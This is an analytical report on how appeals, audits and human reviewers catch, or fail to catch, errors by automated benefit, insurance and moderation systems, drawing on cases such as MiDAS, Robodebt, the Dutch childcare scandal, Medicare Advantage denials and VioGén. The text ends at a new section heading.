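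Claimants won 67% of PIP hearings and 45% of Universal Credit hearings in April to June 2026, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The tribunal received 46,000 social security and child support appeals in those three months, 55% more than a year earlier, but closed only 31,000. The cases it closed were 37 weeks old on average, and the typical PIP reconsideration took another six weeks. Someone whom DWP wrongly refused the standard daily living payment of £76.70 a week would go without about £3,300 over those ten months, though a successful appeal normally brings arrears.

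In Northern Ireland, people who had an oral hearing in 2025–26 won 58.2% of the time, more often than people who did not have one, according to Law Centre NI's *A Breakdown of the Social Security Appeal Statistics*. People with stronger cases may be more likely to ask for a hearing, so speaking may not explain the whole difference. But the difference fits the argument that appellants win by supplying facts that the file leaves out.

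JUSTICE also found that DWP did not appear to have a process for working out why it so often lost appeals and changing its practice. This weakness is more serious when software makes the decisions, because one faulty rule can produce thousands of identical errors.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide whether people had committed benefit fraud. MiDAS compared their claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer did not say how much it had paid each week, the software divided the total equally over the 13 weeks, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in a later lawsuit.

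Suppose a worker earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lost the job, and correctly claimed benefits for the remaining nine. MiDAS would spread the wages over the whole quarter at $400 a week and find nine weeks of undeclared earnings. It would then send the worker a multiple-choice questionnaire and allow ten days for a reply. Some answers automatically produced a finding of fraud, according to another ruling by the District Court. Failing to return the form did too, according to the summary in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). A worker who had moved house and never received the form could therefore be found to have committed fraud.

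In 2017 the state finished re-examining the fraud findings from this period, which concerned 49,910 people. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for unappealed cases.

| Who made the original finding | Cases without an appeal | Reversed by the 2017 review |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
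| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The review thus reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70% of those that nobody had appealed. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. Most of these appeals probably succeeded, since the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But even if all of them had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrongful findings that were eventually identified.

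The state said that most people whose fraud findings were reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. They may still have had to repay the benefits, without the fraud penalty. The state was refunding more than $20.8 million.

A timely protest did not stop Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency from taking Grant Bauserman's money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). In December 2014 the agency told him that he owed $19,910 for fraud. He protested through its website, and his case went to the body that holds hearings, which sent it back to the agency. In June 2015, with the protest still unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. That September, three weeks after he sued, it declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money.

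Other people waited in a backlog of unemployment appeals that peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The station also quoted an advocate who complained that claimants took time off work and travelled to hearings, only to learn on arrival that the case had been dismissed.

The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and made that change binding when it settled a federal lawsuit (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). By then it also faced local television reports and a coming state audit. A congressman, Sander Levin, pressed for a review of old cases. Steadily losing appeals had not been enough to make the agency stop, and it is hard to say which of the other pressures mattered most.

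Compensation took longer still: the Michigan Supreme Court held only in 2022 that Bauserman and others could sue the state for damages, and the state settled the class action for $20 million a few months later. According to State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022), people could not join if the agency had first collected money from them before 9 March 2015. They included people who had suffered from the system for longest.

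### Robodebt and the tribunal rulings that changed nothing

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made the same mistake over longer periods. Its software compared the income people reported to the benefits agency each fortnight with totals from the tax office. If the figures did not match and the person could not produce payslips, sometimes from years before, the agency spread the tax office total evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt. But the law based each fortnight's benefit on what the person had earned in that fortnight. People with irregular hours, such as students and casual workers, could report every dollar correctly and still appear to owe money.

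Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. He called the scheme a "shameful chapter" in the administration of Australian social security.

Some people appealed, and some won. From March 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The agency accepted these rulings for the people who had appealed but kept averaging other people's incomes.

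The agency did not change its practice when it lost at the tribunal. It could do this because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so a claimant in Perth would not know that someone in Sydney had won with the same argument. Appealing to the second level would have risked a public ruling against the whole method, and the agency did not appeal. A royal commission that reported in 2023 criticised the agency for failing to identify and respond to tribunal decisions that raised important legal questions.

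Court cases led to change, although the agency nearly avoided those too. Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, and the agency then recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court little to decide. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken, brought a second case with Victoria Legal Aid's help. The government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful. That month it stopped relying on averages alone, and in 2020 it promised refunds. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, eight years after the tribunal identified the error.

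### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

Software had a smaller part in the Dutch scandal. The tax authority paid parents an allowance that covered most of their childcare costs, and parents paid the rest. From 2013 a model scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. According to *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026), the government had presented the system as a way to replace officials' discretion with objective scoring.

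Under the most damaging rule, which was a legal one, the authority reclaimed the allowance for the entire year if parents could not prove that they had paid their whole share. A hypothetical family has childcare costs of €10,000, receives an allowance of €9,000, and pays €500 of the remaining €1,000. A proportionate rule would recognise costs of €9,500, set the allowance at 90% of that, and reclaim €450. The authority would reclaim the full €9,000. If it decided that the parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it also refused them a normal payment plan.

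The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many of them objected or went to court, but the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. Although an appeal could correct a missing receipt or a wrong date, it could not help parents who had paid slightly too little, because the judges agreed with the authority's reading of the law.

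The Council of State abandoned that interpretation in October 2019 and later acknowledged that it had held it for too long. The national ombudsman, journalists, a few members of parliament and a persistent lawyer had already drawn attention to the parents' treatment. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month.

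The Dutch case suggests that human review is not always enough. Parents had access to officials and to independent judges who could overturn the decisions, but for most of that time the judges were unwilling to question the rule.

### What lawsuits can reach

American claimants have challenged many less famous systems in court. Gules-Guctas, in *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, analysed 71 federal and state court dockets about disability, unemployment and nutrition benefits. The systems departed from the law because of flawed data, poor design choices or the limits of the technology, any of which could distort a legal requirement when programmers turned it into code.

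MiDAS combined at least two of these. Its quarterly wage data lacked the weekly detail that the question required, and its designers chose to fill the gap with an average and to treat a claimant's failure to respond as guilt. An official hearing an appeal can replace the average with that claimant's actual wages, but only someone with authority over the system can repair the design. Gules-Guctas therefore argues for coordinated legal, organisational and technical oversight instead of fixing faults after they occur.

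A faulty system reaches court only if somebody suspects an error and finds the means to sue, so court cases are not a representative sample of faulty systems. An earlier dissertation, *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Gules-Guctas, 2023), draws on interviews, court opinions and testimony to explain who gets to court. Claimants often received no explanation they could understand, and questioning the software at the agencies' own hearings proved futile. Those who obtained relief had persisted without knowing what had gone wrong, and they depended heavily on being able to argue that the agency had denied them due process.

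That legal argument is well suited to challenging automated systems because claimants can make it without understanding the algorithm. Bauserman did not have to analyse MiDAS's code to show that the agency had taken his refund before hearing him. But winning on procedure may only oblige the agency to send a better letter and decide again. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, reviewed a decade of such lawsuits in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020). According to its summary, reposted by The Living Library, relief from the courts is often temporary and almost always comes late.

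In the same organisation's later report with the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban propose involving people sooner. They want current claimants to have a say in whether an agency adopts a system and how it designs and oversees it. They also want overseers who can suspend the software or end its use. A claimant with irregular work could have pointed out the flaw in averaging wages before MiDAS or Robodebt started. This benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that research has not established which forms of oversight work best in benefits. They also point out that agencies buy these systems to process very large numbers of claims cheaply. Thorough oversight uses up part of the saving, which gives agencies a reason to do less of it.

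### Newer systems and decisions that are hard to appeal

These problems have continued after the best-known scandals. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, describes agencies around the world that have wrongly accused thousands of people through fraud-detection algorithms, some of whom went bankrupt or lost their jobs.

Australia automates penalties for jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. In 2022 parliament changed the law so that officials could choose whether to cancel a person's payment, but the computer system kept cancelling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that 964 people had lost their payments this way between April 2022 and July 2024. An ordinary appeal could easily have overlooked the error, because a reviewer might have confirmed that the jobseeker missed the appointments without noticing that no official had decided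 whether to cancel the payment, as the law required.

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag applications for Universal Credit advances, which are for people who cannot wait for their first payment. An internal analysis that became public in 2024 found that the model's results differed significantly between groups, including by age and nationality. DWP responded that a member of staff always makes the final decision. That protects people from an automatic refusal, but a wrong flag can still delay money they need immediately, and they cannot appeal to a tribunal against a delay because it is not a decision.

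The tax authority, HMRC, caused a similar problem in 2025, when it stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested they had left the country for good. The records were incomplete, and some families had only been on holiday. HMRC apologised and changed its checks after journalists reported the cases. Here too, publicity probably got the faulty rule changed sooner than individual challenges would have.

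### Why people do not appeal

Some people don't learn of a decision in time to contest it. Teddy Broe, another plaintiff in the Michigan case, had stopped claiming benefits by the time the agency accused him in 2014. It sent its notices to his online benefits account, which he no longer had reason to open. By the time he wrote to appeal in April 2015, penalties and interest had brought his debt to more than $8,000. The agency took his tax refunds the next month. It at first rejected his appeal as late, but eventually decided in his favour.

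Those who do receive a notice may not understand the accusation. Michigan's auditor concluded that the state unemployment agency had to explain its fraud accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). An unclear notice also makes a deadline harder to meet, because the person has to spend some of the time working out what the letter means. The law does not always allow for this. In the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Scott v Dep't of Labor & Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Ins Agency* (2023), a claimant argued that inadequate notices justified a late appeal, and the judges were divided.

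DWP's research on PIP gives the fullest account of what happens after a decision. Researchers interviewed 37 claimants, 20 of whom had not asked for a reconsideration. Some of the 20 were content with their award. Others could not remember reading that they could challenge the decision, felt exhausted by the application, or assumed that DWP would not change the decision. "If you challenge something, it's a fight," said one claimant who scored no points and gave up.

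The practical obstacles were often small. Claimants could not ask for a reconsideration online, and the form did not come with the decision letter, so people without a printer had to find one. One person spent about an hour and 45 minutes on the phone trying to reach an adviser. Others could not get a specialist's letter within the one-month deadline because they were still waiting for their first appointment, and many did not know that DWP might extend it. These interviews cannot show how common each problem is. But several would be cheap to fix, and they most affect the people the benefit is meant for, such as those who find phone calls frightening or cannot easily leave the house.

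Advice removes some of these obstacles. Charities told claimants what evidence to send, and in some cases copied and posted it for them. Several people had sent too little evidence the first time because they believed DWP would contact their doctor. An adviser could have corrected this belief before the original decision, which would have made an appeal unnecessary.

Recovering a disputed debt before the appeal ends puts further pressure on people. The agency took Bauserman's refund more than six months after it had accused him, although he had protested on time. A person who loses that money may be unable to afford help or time off work for a hearing, and may decide settling is easier. A benefits agency could instead wait until the appeal is decided, as Spanish electricity companies generally must before a disputed cutoff. This would delay the recovery of some genuine debts.

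Even with clearer letters and more advice, each person would still have to start an appeal. In Michigan's 2017 review, by contrast, the agency reopened every case itself, so it reached people who had missed the deadline, ignored the letter or believed the accusation. It reversed about nine times as many findings as appeals had resolved, but by then some of those people had been paying for up to four years.

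## What appeal and reversal rates can and cannot show

In 2017, Michigan re-examined decisions that nobody had appealed. Few organisations do this, so most published figures cover only people who asked for a review. Two fields have unusually large counts of such reviews, health insurance in the United States and the moderation of online platforms in the EU. In health insurance, government auditors also re-decided a random sample of denials, so conclusions drawn from the appeal figures can be checked.

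### Appeals against American health insurers

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Its insurers require prior authorisation for many expensive treatments, meaning the doctor must get the insurer's approval first. In 2024 insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for authorisation, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, an American health policy organisation. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

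Many of these denials are not automated. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but clinical staff decide others or approve what an algorithm recommends, and the published counts do not separate these cases.

Multiplying the two rates shows that insurers overturned about 9.3% of all denials. If every appeal decision was right, at least that share of denials was wrong. On the same assumption, the 2.2% of denials that insurers upheld on appeal were right. Nobody reviewed the other 88.5%. If all of those were right, 9.3% of denials were wrong, and if none were, 97.8% were wrong. In general:

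**lowest possible share wrong = use rate × reversal rate**

**highest possible share wrong = 1 − use rate × (1 − reversal rate)**

The table applies this to four sets of decisions. The nursing facility figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog. They cover patients who needed short-term nursing or therapy after a hospital stay. Traditional Medicare is the version the government runs itself. Marketplace plans are policies people buy for themselves through HealthCare.gov. Their figures come from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) and concern bills for treatment already given.

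| Decisions | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorisation, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |
| Marketplace plans, in-network bills, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

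The gap between the two limits always equals the share of denials that nobody appealed, so a reversal rate of 95% leaves the range as wide as a rate of 30% would. For Medicare Advantage as a whole, the correction share could be anything from 9.5% to 100%.

The marketplace figures are the least informative, because people appealed only about 263,000 of 85 million denials. (KFF calculates that insurers upheld 66% of these appeals, but dividing its published totals gives 63%. The difference is probably due to the government withholding small counts, and it barely changes the limits.) Many people may not know their options. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of marketplace customers knew they had a right to an outside review.

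Providers can also get a denied bill paid without a formal appeal. *Variation in medical claim denials*, an analysis of insurance claims, found that Medicare Advantage insurers initially denied 10.5% of bills for professional services but later reversed 60.8% of those denials. That is a share of all denials, not only of those appealed, so providers presumably got many of them paid by correcting and resubmitting the bill. A provider that has already done the work has billing staff and a strong reason to persist, while a patient whose insurer refuses to cover a scan may go without it.

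KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in marketplace plans. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate the limits for these newer figures or use them to narrow the range. The 67% covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so it does not show that the Medicare Advantage rate has fallen from 80.7%.

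### Complaints to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users contest a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account. They can complain to the platform, which must not decide the complaint by automated means alone, and they can go to an independent dispute settlement body. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms since the law took effect, and that platforms had reversed about 50 million (30%) of them.

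This total combines removals by software with removals by human moderators, so it cannot show which kind is wrong more often. Estimating the overall error rate would also require the number of decisions that users did not contest. Many of those decisions probably involve spam, whose senders may not bother to complain because they can open another account.

Independent bodies reviewed far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025 they handled just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These bodies may be tougher on platforms than the platforms' own reviewers, but people who take a dispute to them may also have stronger cases.

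Missing evidence further complicates the comparison. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, asks platforms for the post that led to a suspension, but it complained in Tech Policy Press that they fail to supply the post in the vast majority of suspension disputes. If a body rules for the user whenever a platform sends nothing, its reversal rate will rise even though nobody has judged the post.

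### Why a reversal rate can be high or low

Two hypothetical sets of 1,000 denials both match Medicare Advantage's appeal and reversal rates for 2024. In the first, 100 denials are wrong, and 93 of the people wrongly denied appeal, as do 22 people whose denials were right. In the second, 807 denials are wrong and people appeal more or less at random, so 93 of the 115 who appeal were wrongly denied. Perfect reviewers would reverse 93 of the 115 appealed denials in either set, but they would correct 93% of the errors in the first and less than 12% in the second.

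New evidence and reviewers' habits can also change the rate. The table lists the main explanations and a way to check each one.

| | If the reversal rate is high | If it is low | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decisions | Many are wrong | Few are wrong | Re-decide a random sample of unappealed cases |
| People who appeal | Most have strong cases | Many have weak cases, or people with strong cases give up | Help a random group to appeal and see how often they win |
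| Evidence | Appellants supply missing documents | Appellants cannot get documents or do not know what is missing | Record whether each reversal relied on something new |
| Reviewers | They give way too easily | They defer to the first decision | Have independent reviewers judge the same files without knowing the outcome |

The evidence is mixed on whether people appeal only strong cases when appeals are rare. In traditional Medicare in 2022, patients and providers appealed 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. They appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. These figures fit that pattern, but Kaiser, an insurer that generally runs its own hospitals, had both the lowest appeal rate in Medicare Advantage in 2024 (1.6%) and the lowest reversal rate (51%).

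People may also misjudge their chances. According to a research summary from the Scholars Strategy Network, many patients were less inclined to file insurance appeals because they underestimated how often those appeals succeed. Some of these patients probably had good cases.

When an appeal includes new evidence, it is harder to say whether the original decision was wrong. If a doctor forgets to attach a test result, the insurer may be right to refuse the request on the information it has, even though the patient needs the treatment. If the insurer reverses its decision after the doctor sends the result, that does not show that its software or staff made a mistake, although the appeal has corrected a wrong outcome for the patient.

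Reversal rates may also reflect reviewers' incentives. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in marketplace plans. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that this automatic review encourages insurers to consider appeals more carefully. In 2025 the insurer Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage but 54% in its marketplace plans. The patients and treatments also differ, so the automatic review may not fully explain the gap.

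Appeal decisions are also almost useless for identifying wrong denials when an insurer reverses nearly all of the denials that are appealed. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of the nursing facility denials that patients appealed, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Either nearly all of those denials were wrong, or the insurer reversed them for almost anyone who appealed, whether or not they were wrong. Kathleen Holt, Connecticut's health care advocate, told ProPublica that insurers can deny care more aggressively because they know few people will appeal. The UnitedHealth figure is consistent with that accusation but cannot prove it, because it does not show why the insurer denied the requests.

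Low reversal rates are also hard to interpret. The Dutch Council of State upheld an all-or-nothing rule against parents for years, so a low success rate in those cases would have reflected the court's legal error rather than good first decisions. On platforms, users can often complain with a few clicks and have little to lose. That may bring in many hopeless complaints and keep the reversal rate low even if moderators make many mistakes.

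### The rise in successful appeals in New York

New York patients who lose an appeal to their insurer can often take the case to independent clinicians. Joseph Dov Bruch and colleagues studied 51,394 of these external appeals in a 2026 research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The reversal rate rose from 38% in 2019 to 52.5% in 2025, according to *Huge Rates of Insurance Denials Get Overturned by Independent Review Experts* (2026), a MedPage Today article reprinted by the mental health association MHANYS.

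Appeals also rose, from 4,128 to 9,805 a year. But the data begin on 31 May 2019, so the first figure probably covers only seven months. On that basis, appeals per day rose by about half.

If the extra appellants had mostly had weaker cases, the reversal rate should have fallen. Insurers may have made worse decisions, doctors may have learned to write better appeals, or reviewers may have become more generous. The researchers assumed that each reversal was correct. One of them, Ayesha Rahim, told MedPage Today that they could not distinguish between the possible explanations without a comparison group.

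Healthcare Dive reports that reversal rates also varied by insurer, from about 36% to 85%. Ranking insurers by this figure alone would be unfair. KFF's *Consumer Appeal Rights in Private Health Coverage* explains that most denials by private health plans do not qualify for outside review, and that the plans decide which ones do. An insurer that corrects its obvious mistakes early will send harder cases to the independent reviewers and may lose a smaller share of them, while one that blocks patients' weaker appeals from outside review could lose a larger share.

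### What auditors found in a random sample of denials

The most direct way to narrow the range is to re-decide cases whether or not anyone appealed. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this for 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The auditors examined a random sample of 247 prior authorisation denials from the first week of June 2019. Experts in medical coding checked each denial against Medicare's rules, and doctors reviewed the cases that depended on medical need. A panel of three doctors had to agree before the auditors counted a refused treatment as necessary.

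An estimated 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). Based on the 2019 appeal figures alone, that share could have been anywhere from about 6% to 99%. The reversal rate was above 80%, but it would have been a serious mistake to infer that most denials were wrong. The Better Medicare Alliance, an industry group, pointed out that nearly nine in ten denials had followed the rules, according to News From The States' *Government watchdog*.

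But insurers had corrected few of their errors. The auditors estimated that the 15 insurers wrongly denied 1,631 requests that week and reversed 343 of those denials within three months. The estimated correction share was 21%, but the true figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower because the sample contained few such cases. Insurers reversed every wrong denial in the sample that someone had appealed. The errors remained because most people affected did not appeal, so better reviewers would have made little difference.

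The audit also suggests that many successful appeals did not correct a mistake in the original decision. Insurers overturned more than 6% of all their denials in 2019, but the auditors estimated that only 2.8% of denials were both wrong and reversed within three months. Missing documents or appeals that took longer than three months could explain the difference. Part of the difference may also be chance, since the confidence interval for the 2.8% extends to 5.7%.

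Some of the errors depended on how the auditors read the rules. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare's rules had no such limit, but federal guidance was unclear about when insurers could add their own criteria. A later rule, which KFF says has applied to coverage since 2024, bars Medicare Advantage insurers from making prior authorisation more restrictive than traditional Medicare, so the same refusal would be harder to defend now.

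The auditors also checked 183 denied bills for treatment already given and estimated that 18.1% should have been paid. Human error caused some of the wrongful denials, and faulty software caused others. In one case, a system picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider, so the provider appeared to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer discovered the fault only when the auditors asked for the file. It then paid the $108 bill and told the auditors that the same fault might have affected 163 other requests. An appeal might have recovered the $108 without anyone checking for other affected requests, which supports Huq's preference for audits when a fault affects many people.

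The auditors worked from records insurers sent them, so they could easily have missed errors in a patient's own file, and the 13.3% may be too low. Auditors could reduce this problem by contacting some of the patients in the sample, including those who never appealed.

The audit is also old. The inspector general's 2026 report on nursing facilities counted appeals instead of re-deciding a random sample of denials, so its 95% reversal rate does not show how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. The inspector general said the rate raised concerns about those denials, which is reasonable, but in 2019 a reversal rate above 80% coincided with an error rate of about 13%.

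Platforms could audit their decisions more easily than health insurers could, because the post itself is often most of the evidence. By reviewing separate random samples of removals by software and by human moderators, they could find out which are wrong more often and how many of each kind's errors the complaints process corrects.

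## How often reviewers overrule the machine in practice

Audits like the one of Medicare Advantage are rare. Organisations whose staff approve a machine's recommendations more often report an agreement rate, the share of recommendations that staff accept. Spanish police reportedly accept about 95% of risk scores in domestic violence cases, and Polish job centres accepted more than 96% of the categories that software suggested for unemployed people. Critics often treat such figures as proof that staff don't check the recommendations.

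### Why a 95% agreement rate proves little

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 500 of them are wrong. The table shows how four hypothetical reviewers would change the number of errors.

| Invented reviewer | Agreement rate | Errors corrected | New errors | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 95% | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 500 cases and is right in half | 95% | 250 | 250 | 500 |
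| Overrides 500 cases at random | 95% | 25 | 475 | 950 |
| Never looks | 100% | 0 | 0 | 500 |

The first three reviewers have the same agreement rate, but one removes every error and another nearly doubles the number of errors. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help only when more than half of them are right. A low agreement rate therefore does not prove that review is careful either.

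To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong. An organisation could plant wrong ones, as airports do when they project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to test their staff. Otherwise researchers must wait for someone to discover a fault, or find out what happened to people afterwards. Outcomes are hard to interpret when the machine predicts a risk, because a person at low risk will sometimes come to harm even if the prediction was sound.

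### Domestic violence scores in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports abuse by a partner, police enter the details into a system called VioGén, which scores her risk of further violence. The score determines her protection, from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Officers can raise the score if they think she is in greater danger.

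AlgorithmWatch traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study. Eticas, a Spanish research organisation, repeats it in an outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, and concludes that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. The Markup cautions in *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) that Eticas had limited data. Officials gave the same figure to the New York Times in 2024, so either police behaviour had barely changed in ten years or the officials were quoting the old study.

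The Times article, which The Star in Malaysia ran as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), reports that at least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that VioGén had scored 55 of the women as negligible or low risk. Australia's ABC News puts the total number of deaths at 274.

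Those 55 cases are the right place to look for failures of review, but the count alone doesn't show that officers missed anything. Showing that would require establishing what each officer knew and whether it justified a higher score. The count also doesn't show that the scores were useless. The system did distinguish between the two lowest risk groups, since 14% of women scored as low risk later reported further harm, compared with 8% of those scored as negligible. Officers can't settle case by case whether 14% should count as "low", which is a decision for the ministry that set the categories.

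The woman herself is often best placed to say that her score is too low, but only 35% of the women in Eticas' audit knew their score. In 2025 Spain introduced VioGén 2, a revised system that no longer has the "negligible" category.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A caseworker interviewed each person and filled in 16 items of a 24-item questionnaire, and the system completed the other eight from its records. The software gave each answer up to eight points, added up the points and recommended a profile. People in profile III lost access to almost all training and job programmes. They made up 33% of the unemployed, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research.

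*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that caseworkers changed fewer than 4% of the software's profiles. They had the final say but had to justify a decision only when it differed from the recommendation. The official count misses some disagreement because caseworkers sometimes chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted, which left no record of an override.

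It is also unclear what would have counted as an error. The law required help suited to each person's needs, but the labour ministry adjusted the formula until it divided people in fixed proportions, at first 20% in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. The ministry kept the formula secret, so caseworkers could not tell whether a surprising profile was a mistake or the result of a quota. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that unemployed people could not appeal against their profile, which left the caseworker as the only safeguard.

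Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government should have put the rules on personal data in a statute rather than a regulation. The ruling did not depend on how well caseworkers had reviewed the profiles.

The UK Home Office has a similar arrangement for immigration enforcement. Its tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), searches the department's records and recommends which case staff should consider next and what action they might take. In a freedom of information case that the ICO decided in November 2024, the Home Office said that staff accept or reject each recommendation, that they have no targets for doing either, and that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool".

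Training manuals obtained by the campaign group Privacy International describe how staff respond to the tool's recommendations. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that an official who rejects a recommendation must tick boxes and write an explanation, while one who agrees clicks a button marked "accept". The Home Office deserves credit for not setting targets, but an official with a long list of cases still saves time by agreeing. The explanations would help improve the tool, and the Home Office could collect them without favouring acceptance if it also asked for them in a random sample of accepted cases.

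On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses to review the electronic tagging of migrants. According to Computer Weekly, Privacy International argues in the 94-page complaint that "design nudges" encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The Home Office could largely answer this allegation by publishing how often staff reject recommendations and how long they spend on each one. Uber lost its case in Amsterdam partly because it had no such evidence about its own reviewers.

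### Denials that doctors signed in bulk

The time reviewers spend on each case can show how closely they examined it, which an agreement rate does not. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. It compared a patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it. If they did not match, a company doctor signed the denial, often in a large batch. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

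Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors were not reviewing the denials individually. This does not show that the denials were wrong, since a simple matching rule may be right most of the time. Cigna replied that it used the system only for inexpensive, routine procedures and only after treatment, so that no patient went without care. A denial could still leave the patient with the bill. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, according to a company document that ProPublica obtained.

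Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead. The judge ruled on whether the claims were legally adequate and made no finding about how the doctors had worked.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long an older patient would need care in a nursing facility. The families of two patients who had died sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the predictions to cut off payment against doctors' advice and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. The news site STAT had reported that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If so, employees were required to agree with the tool. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and says it is a guide to the care a patient may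 need.

The plaintiffs also claim that the tool is wrong 90% of the time, because about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. The Medicare audit showed why appeal figures cannot support this claim, and a denial also involves more than the tool's estimate. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith continue, again without deciding whether the allegations were true.

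In October 2024, investigators for a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of the process. The timing is suspicious, but other changes in those years could have contributed, and the denial rate does not measure nH Predict's accuracy.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

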